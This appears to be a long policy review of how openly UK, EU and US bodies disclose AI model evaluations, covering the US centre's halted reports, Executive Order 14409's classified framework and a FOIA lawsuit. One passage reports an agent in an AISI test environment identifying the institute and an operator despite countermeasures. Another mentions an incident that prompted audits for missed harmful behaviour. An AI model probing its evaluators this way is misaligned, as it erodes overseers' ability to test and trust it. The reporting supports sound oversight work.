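A reviewer can't work out how many models AISI has tested by assuming that it tests every important one. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the model's release in September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to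 a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

Official letters are therefore worth searching for tests that AISI never announced on its blog. The government published another letter online on November 30, AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Joint tests and the European rules

Members of the international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, run joint exercises and publish methods and pooled results. One exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or threaten computer security. Its stated purpose was to improve testing methods. The network's meetings in 2026 produced statements of best practice and open questions.

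Joint exercises can show whether different institutes get the same result from the same test. They are a poor source for a disclosure ratio, though, because members have to pick tasks they can share across borders, which probably excludes the most sensitive national tests.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when information from the developer is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 101 allows fines for developers who refuse access.

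Article 78 limits what the Office can disclose. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts the Office appoints, must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain. The article specifically protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, and public and national security. The Office can't waive these limits, whereas AISI can relax its own publication policy.

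The Office could probably publish pooled results without company names and still meet its duty of confidentiality, provided that readers couldn't work out a trade secret from the charts. But Article 92 doesn't oblige it to publish its evaluations, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence that no evaluation took place.

### The case for withholding, and its cost

Keeping task details secret can deny attackers useful information and prevent developers from training on the questions. AISI could publish the number of tests it has run without losing either benefit.

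For the safeguard tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI tools and details of their defences that were not public. Publishing those details would help attackers and might make companies less willing to cooperate. Spies and hackers may also target evaluators. A study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that the access outside evaluators receive is itself a serious security problem, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Test environments can reveal information too. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite countermeasures.

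AISI decides which domains to report, when to report them and whether to name the model, so outsiders have to trust its selection. Since it depends on voluntary agreements with developers, it has a motive to avoid embarrassing them. There is no direct evidence that it has suppressed a result for this reason, and the fact that it named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the incident report counts against the suspicion. Anthropic's decision not to provide Mythos 5.1 the following month is not good evidence of retaliation, because de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

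Selection can mislead readers even when the testers are honest. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that no models in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. After the July incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The December statement could still be true, since the models in the July exercise were newer. But it depended on what AISI had looked for in its transcripts, and readers could not judge how thorough that search had been.

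An independent reviewer with access to the unpublished records could judge it, so the planned METR review matters beyond the incident itself. AISI could also reduce the problem, without releasing anything dangerous, by publishing how many evaluations it completes in each domain each year. It has already given totals for models, and counts by domain would not reveal any test questions or company scores.

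## Dating the halt in public reports from the US testing centre

In May 2026, the American centre published the total number of its evaluations, but not a breakdown by domain. Within weeks, the White House reportedly told it to remove the announcement. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments of models. A reviewer who finds little from the centre in the second half of 2026 could attribute this to the June order or conclude that the centre had stopped testing. To tell which, the reviewer needs a list of what the centre published before June, a date by which officials had given the order, and evidence of whether staff kept testing afterwards.

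### What the centre had published by May 2026

On May 5, NIST announced agreements between the centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover tests before a model's release, assessments after it, and joint research. NIST added that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. It listed the agreements' purposes as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities, and did not mention publication. In the same release, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations.

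Some websites have since changed what that figure means. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations, which served as a shared public baseline. NIST wrote only that the centre had completed them. The mistake makes the June halt look like the closure of a large public archive, when the centre and its predecessor had published just five reports by then and have added two since:

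| Published | Model evaluated | Developer | Joint with UK institute | Days since previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 19, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | Yes | – |
| Dec 18, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Yes | 29 |
| Sept 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | No | 286 |
| Dec 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | No | 73 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | No | 140 |
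| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | No | 77 |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only, preliminary) | Moonshot AI (China) | Yes | 6 |

The table counts each report once, under the model or models it was mainly about. NIST's lists are incomplete, so a reviewer has to combine several pages to find all seven reports. On June 4, NIST's list of the centre's output had 21 entries, including four model evaluations, but the report on Kimi K2 Thinking was missing. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news included the Kimi K3 assessment but not the one on GLM-5.2.

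With five reports published by May 5, the disclosure ratio is:

published evaluations ÷ completed evaluations = 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%

The true figure is a little lower, because NIST said "more than 40". That count may also cover only evaluations under agreements with developers, since NIST mentions those just before saying that the centre has completed more than 40 "such evaluations". The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a Chinese open-weight model. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the public site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. If the 40 include only tests under agreements, only the two joint reports from 2024 count as published, and the ratio falls below 5%.

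A looser count, by model, gives a higher ratio. The reports on Chinese models also include scores for American ones, which the centre tests for comparison. NIST's page on Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, has scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. By May 5 the centre had published capability scores for at least ten models, which would make the ratio about 25% if each of the 40 evaluations covered one model. The strict count seems closest to what NIST wrote. But NIST never defined what it counted as an evaluation, so a reviewer who needs a single figure could say that the centre had published at most about one evaluation in eight, counting by report.

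Results that a developer publishes should be listed separately from the centre's own reports. CyberScoop reported on an OpenAI blog post about the company's work with the American and British institutes, which included attacks on OpenAI's AI agents. The post shows that the tests took place, but OpenAI decided what to disclose, so we can learn little from it about the centre's own openness.

Every report the centre has published since December 18, 2024 has been mainly about a Chinese model. By the time of the reported order in June 2026, the centre hadn't published a report devoted to an American model for almost 18 months. The order came too late to explain that gap, and inactivity doesn't explain it either, given the 40 evaluations. The centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI evidently didn't rule out publication, since both 2024 reports cover those companies' models. The AI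 Action Plan's directive on Chinese models may account for part of the pattern, but the public record doesn't show why the reports on American models stopped.

### The reported order

The instruction to halt became public on June 9, in the Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried. People familiar with the matter said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. They also said that the White House had told the centre to remove the May announcement while officials were finishing the executive order, and that the centre was still evaluating models internally.

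The claim about the May announcement has some support, because the announcement is missing from both of the NIST lists above. But each list also lacks a report that NIST certainly published, so the absence is only weak evidence that anyone removed the announcement. The press-release service EIN Presswire still has a full copy of NIST's text, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's side of the arrangement. When tracking a government body, it helps to save dated copies of its pages and to look for announcements on its partners' sites if a page disappears.

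The best evidence that testing continued is from NIST. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story, and NIST says the centre completed its assessment of the model on July 8. The centre therefore started and finished at least one evaluation while reportedly under orders not to publish.

The order itself has much weaker support. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross about "reports" of the order, and the first footnote of his letter, Budd (2026), cites the same story. A reviewer who cited all three would have only one source for the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it. She told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work.

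The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026), but didn't say how it knew. It cited two unnamed former officials for a different claim, about the centre's reporting line to the White House. So the claims about the order, Cairncross's part in it, and the instruction to remove the May announcement still depend on unnamed people. The Journal is a serious newspaper that apparently had access to several officials, and its account is probably right in outline. But a careful review would write that officials "reportedly" told the centre to stop.

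### What came out after June

On July 17, 38 days after the Journal's story, NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment. Six days later it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public record does not show whether the reported order was narrower than the Journal's sources suggested, officials relaxed it, or they made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would fit the AI Action Plan's directive.

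The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day of release, so someone was still editing it nine days after the centre finished its assessment. The report may have been waiting for clearance from outside the centre, but staff could as easily have been doing routine checks, since nine days is not long for a government document.

The July reports also contain results for American models. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compares the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The developers' system-level safeguards were switched off. One of the tests is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.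 A reviewer looking only for reports with an American model in the title would miss the American models' scores.

NIST seems to have published no model assessments since July 23, apart from an update to the Kimi K3 page on August 12. NIST's mid-November list has nothing later, and on November 24 the centre's NIST home page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates". Neither page is complete (the home page, for instance, omits the newer Kimi K3 assessment), but both are consistent with the Associated Press account.

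The centre has continued to publish guidance and methods. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the same month, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark through its partnership with the centre. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a NIST cybersecurity programme's report on a May meeting of more than 400 people.

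On November 24 the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments until February 22. The draft's number, SP 2400-801, does not follow the centre's earlier series. The centre's guide to automated tests, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was AI 800-2, and AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 followed. Someone searching for the next "AI 800" document, or for "AI" in the title, could easily miss the new draft.

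The centre has released no known assessment of a named model since July 23, 2026, but it has continued to publish methods and guidance, so the statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Outsiders can use a guide to measuring uplift to help judge how the centre thinks about weapons-related tests, but not to find out whether any model it tested gave a novice useful help.

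### Other explanations for the silence

Nobody could have detected an order from the publication dates alone. When the Journal's story appeared in June, only 39 days had passed since the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even the 124 days from July 23 to November 24 were within the centre's normal range, since it had already gone longer between reports twice, with gaps of 286 and 140 days.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. According to the Hindustan Times copy of the Journal's story, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign in April, days after he took charge, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported on July 21 that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the centre temporarily. A Commerce Department official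 said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim, and officials there expected to name a successor within weeks. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director and had lost other staff.

A small unit with an acting director and fewer staff might publish less without being ordered to. The vacancy alone didn't stop publication, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out three days after news of Fall's resignation. But that assessment was a joint exercise already under way when he left, and starting new ones may have been harder. The timing fits a lack of leadership about as well as it fits the reported order, and both may have contributed.

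The evidence for an order is strongest for the five weeks after June 9. The Journal named an official and described an instruction reportedly in place by then, but didn't say when officials gave it. NIST's dates show that the centre was testing a model in the weeks that followed. For the months after July 23, a reviewer has only the Associated Press's general statement and the absence of reports. A finished assessment that officials held back, or a written instruction still in force, would be stronger evidence. Budd's letter went to two officials who could say whether such an instruction exists, so any reply would be worth finding.

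### The security case and the objections

No official has publicly explained why the administration would halt the reports. The Journal presents the order as part of a wider White House effort to tighten control over AI as national-security concerns grow. It reports that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed to give security more weight in model evaluations. Gizmodo links the order to fears that people might use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

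The usual reasons for secrecy are to avoid helping attackers and to protect unreleased products. These can justify withholding task details and some early results, but they are less convincing for summary scores, because the government itself published cyber scores for three leading American models in July.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows what defenders can gain from publication. It came out on July 23, and Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model by July 27. NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access, but cautioned that the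 simulation had no active defenders. Security staff could use that information, and the caution would help them avoid overreacting.

Publication also lets readers notice discrepancies and ask about them. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, gives 21.4%. The centre may have used a different set-up for the second test. Readers can't ask about any similar discrepancies in the unpublished evaluations.

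Some officials doubted that security was the whole motive. People who spoke to the Journal said colleagues saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Officials could sincerely want more control for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular report is dangerous. But only unnamed people have described this dispute, and some may have been on the losing side.

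Senator Ted Budd dated his letter June 26, and his office released it four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the NSA and asked officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His two examples of useful reports were both evaluations of DeepSeek models. The two reports published in July were of the kind he had praised, but there is no evidence that his letter prompted them.

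The Associated Press wrote that Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had asked in June. It may have meant an August 13 letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. A footnote in Khanna (2026) cites the Kimi K3 assessment, so his staff knew about at least one report published after the reported halt.

OpenAI publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities the week before the Journal's story appeared, but this was not a protest against the halt. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated testing and already had relationships with leading companies. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials judged a model risky. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer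 the civilian tester they know. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment regardless of who ran it.

Outside researchers have mainly objected to the lack of explanation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the same reporter that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. If the centre resumed publishing but released only final scores, outsiders still couldn't see such mistakes.

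## Reading the classified US framework through the records withheld

The American centre has published seven reports on models it tested. Officials have published no tests, threshold or scores for the separate review President Trump ordered in June 2026. Outsiders have the text of the order, some accounts from people officials briefed, and a list of the records the government withheld in a lawsuit. That list is more informative than it looks, but it is easy to overinterpret.

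### What the order sets up

Section 3, the testing section of Executive Order 14409, requires three officials to build the classified cyber benchmark and design a voluntary framework through which developers can bring models to the government. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, has only a consulting role, which leaves the civilian testing centre with a marginal role in the scheme.

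The central decision belongs to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The text is slightly ambiguous about what that decision covers. Officials must "determine the threshold" above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. Commentators generally take it to include decisions about individual models too, and they are probably right, since somebody has to apply the threshold.

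The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under the order. The benchmark also concerns what a model can do, so officials could fully comply with the order without testing whether an AI agent would break its own rules.

Besides lending a covered model to the government for up to 30 days, a developer can use the framework to ask whether a model in development is covered and to help choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to these partners, who may then have it for some time before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before a model's release, so a reviewer who counts back 30 days from the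 public launch could look for signs of a government review in the wrong month.

Section 2 of the order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* describes a Treasury-led body that coordinates scanning for flaws, checks reported flaws and decides which to fix first. Nothing in that description involves testing AI models for danger, so GOLD EAGLE doesn't belong in a count of government evaluations.

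### Is the review mandatory?

The order does not give the executive branch power to decide which companies can release a model. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some accounts give the impression that companies need permission, including Allen (2026), who writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but that a May draft already contained the same prohibition as Section 3(c). An early draft did ask for more time with each model, up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites.

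On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a mandatory export-control directive. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the directive led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. The timing makes the confusion understandable, but the bureau issued the directive under export-control law, not under Trump's order.

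A company might also feel that it can't safely refuse a voluntary review. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought that participation could be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. That fear seems reasonable after what happened to Anthropic. Breaking Defense reported that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. This doesn't contradict the order, because the voluntary part is early access, and the NSA doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can buy or download. A careful review would call early access "voluntary under the order" and add that outsiders don't know how free companies feel to decline.

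### What officials disclosed in August

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had met its August 1 deadline. The official would not describe the framework and said its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

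The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. At that briefing, officials said they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

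The fullest account of the framework's contents, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), relies on people who know about the briefing. It reports that the framework covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose national-security risks, and that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly want versions that are nearly ready to launch, and various administration officials will run the reviews instead of one agency. This differs from the order, which sets the boundary by a cyber threshold and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Officials may have narrowed the scheme when they wrote the framework, or Fortune's sources may have simplified it. By August 5, the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering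 Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The order does not require the government to publish the framework, the threshold or any result, and neither agencies nor companies have to disclose that a review took place. If nobody has mentioned a review of a model, its developer may have submitted the model without announcing it, declined to submit it or never had a reason to. Some companies have announced that they took part, but a list built from their announcements would include only the reviews they chose to mention.

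### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. When a requester sues, the agency normally has to justify its refusals in a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it, because a requester can't challenge the withholding of a record without knowing roughly what it is. The index also gives outsiders a partial catalogue of work the government is keeping secret.

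Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sent the same request on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's text, the companies that officials had invited or considered, and the framework's legal authority, as well as GOLD EAGLE's terms, participants and legal basis. The group also asked which search terms the agencies used and where they looked. Other requesters should do the same, because these details help distinguish records that don't exist from records that nobody searched for properly.

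The group did not send its request to the NSA or NIST, and it said in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. Even if the group won completely, it would therefore be unlikely to get any test results.

ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and, in a motion filed that day, asked for a completed search by September 15 and for the records and a Vaughn index by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026).

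The science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the first 20 or so, which are mostly grey boxes. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found almost nothing in the release except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, were part of the discussion. The pages also show that the office holds a fair amount of paper on the subject, but they contain nothing about how anyone tests a model.

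On October 30 ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld everything it listed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September. The most detailed account of the index is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a website that covers AI disputes. It describes these records:

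| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to Sept 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

That makes 30 records and 60 pages. The programme may have other records, because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request on September 15 to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority. It dropped its request for the names of participating companies, so the lack of such a list in the index is not evidence that none exists. The 132 pages can't simply be added to the 60, because the same document may be in both sets.

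### The exemptions in plain words

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. In its letter, ONCD claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That phrase does not make the level of classification clear, because it matches neither the usual test for top secret ("exceptionally grave damage") nor the one for secret ("serious damage").

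The claim is hard to reconcile with the statement of the official who described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or may have meant most of the document rather than all of it. Officials may also have classified it later, which US rules have long allowed, within limits, even after a FOIA request. That would have been awkward for them because they had already briefed companies on the contents. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

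Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. It isn't obvious how that law protects a framework written by officials, and a judge may well ask for a better explanation than an index usually gives.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. ONCD used it only for the messages to AI labs, saying that their lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

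Exemption 5 lets the government withhold privileged communications. ONCD invoked the privileges for presidential communications, legal advice, and deliberation before a decision. The deliberation privilege protects drafts and advice much better than it protects a finished policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, so Hammond's argument may not settle the matter. But the government will find it harder to claim that a text is a confidential presidential communication if officials have also shared it with technology companies.

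All these claims come from one party to a lawsuit. In an unrelated FOIA case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that judges review an agency's refusal afresh, interpret the exemptions narrowly and put the burden of justification on the agency. Until a judge has reviewed the refusal in this case, a reviewer can write that the government *claims* the framework is classified.

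### What each detail supports

For the seven-page framework, the index entry supports only modest conclusions:

| Detail | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Officials wrote a document for the scheme and called it voluntary | What makes a model "covered", and whether companies feel free to decline |
| Date | A version existed the day before the deadline, as the White House official implied | Whether it was final, and whether anyone has changed it since |
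| Length | The document is short, and probably describes procedure more than tests | Whether there are annexes or separate technical documents |
| Author | At least one of the four agencies had a copy; no author is reported | Who wrote it, and who runs the reviews |
| Exemptions | The government claims that it is classified, protected by statute and privileged | Whether a court would agree, and which passages are sensitive |

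The title refers to "Covered Models", whereas the order's term is "covered frontier model". This could be ordinary shorthand, or the framework could have its own definition, which would fit the broader description that Fortune's sources gave. So it's risky to assume that every "covered model" in the index is one that the NSA's director found to be over the cyber threshold.

The 28 messages are more revealing than the framework's entry because they concern the scheme in use. According to the government's description, AI companies submitted lists of customers, and officials replied with the partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. Outsiders previously had no documentary account of this procedure. The description also suggests that the government played a more active part than the order's phrase about collaborating to select partners implies.

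But 28 messages could concern 28 models or one, and a single email could clear a hundred partners. The earliest message is from June 25, 36 days before the date on the framework and around the time when, according to Protect Democracy, OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. So officials were already clearing partners under some earlier arrangement, and the messages can't all be evidence of the finished framework in use. Counting only the entries dated after July 31 in the index, which Protect Democracy has posted online, would give a better measure of that use. The last message, from September 17, is probably close to the date of the search, so it doesn't show that officials stopped then.

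The draft order is the only record ONCD cited as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. According to the index, it includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. It is dated nine days before Trump signed the final order. Perhaps no later legal memo exists, but the Justice Department is not a defendant, so this search would not cover any memo in its own files.

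The index reportedly has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. This gap is more informative than most because the Treasury leads GOLD EAGLE and is one of the four defendants. A competent search should have found any written terms the Treasury sent to companies. The most likely explanations are that companies joined without a formal document, that another agency sent the terms, or that the search was poor.

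By contrast, the lack of an entry for the benchmark is not evidence either way, since the group didn't ask for it. The framework has been written and officials have cleared trusted partners, so both count as "carried out" on the four levels of evidence, although the evidence for the partners is the government's own description. The benchmark may not have got past "ordered". The official who spoke in August confirmed that the framework was complete, but the reported remarks didn't mention the benchmark. If officials are designating covered models as the order requires, they must have some kind of test, but the index contains no information about its quality.

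### Who checks the NSA's work

With no public results, the quality of the tests depends on whoever reviews them inside the government. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu argues that the order leaves this check too weak because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts placed to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, and three departments share the job of building the benchmark, but they all belong to the same administration, and the order doesn't require any of them to agree with the director's decision.

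Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are independently run organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure facilities and staff with cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu concedes that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

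The proposal deals better with pressure from companies than with pressure from the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and a centre that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is bad. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They do help with speed and security clearances, but they also make the centres less independent. A second team that reran the tests could still catch technical errors, such as a poor set-up that hides what a model can do. The public would probably not see that team's findings, but it could at least learn that someone had checked the tests.

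Liu's other proposal would help outsiders more directly. NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or water company could judge whether it qualified, and a reviewer could compare the criteria with any partners whose names became public.

### How much of the framework needs to be secret

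There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it and avoid designation. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which attacks worry American officials most, and perhaps which ones they think they can stop. The tests might also rely on software flaws that are not yet public. The White House has argued in general terms that parts of the evaluation must stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*.

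These reasons apply much less to the procedure. It's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which office receives a model, how a developer applies or what rules protect the developer's data. A smaller company needs to know all this before it can decide whether to take part. Semafor found concern in the industry that firms left out of the August briefing would stay away for lack of information. More than two dozen groups from the left and right later asked for publication, Semafor reported. Their letter concerned the "parameters of the process", which need not include the threshold.

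Protect Democracy made the same distinction when it left the threshold out of its request. The dispute over the framework is therefore largely about whether officials can separate the procedure from the secrets in a seven-page document. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but ONCD claims that it can release nothing from the 60 pages. That is a strong claim about a document whose title the government has already disclosed and which an official had called unclassified. A judge can test the claim by reading the pages in private.

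Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and the press seems not to have reported one by early December. Anyone who cites the case should check the docket of the federal district court in Washington (number 1:26-cv-03064), since a ruling or a new production of records may get no news coverage.

Two other changes could affect the case. The 2015 law behind the Exemption 3 claim will expire in December unless Congress renews it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, though this might not affect existing records. Sean Cairncross, who ran ONCD when it refused the request, is leaving. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names his successor as Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Davies could release some of the pages without waiting for a judge, but there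 is no public sign that she intends to.

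## Tracing evaluation work in defence, intelligence and nuclear agencies

Protect Democracy's lawsuit led the government to list the records it was withholding on one programme. No such list exists for most defence, intelligence and nuclear testing of AI, so reviewers have to rely on evidence of that testing in public orders, budgets, contracts and hearings.

### Eight kinds of trace

Directives are a sensible place to start because they usually name an agency and set a deadline. A reviewer can then look for the money and the work that should follow. The table lists the traces in the order to check them, with the level of evidence each usually reaches on its own.

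| Trace | Where to look | Usual level | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | White House site, govinfo.gov, GOV.UK | Ordered | The agency may miss the deadline, or a later president may cancel the order |
| Budget documents | Agencies' requests to Congress, British departmental estimates | Funded, once legislators approve | A line for AI may cover buying it, not testing it |
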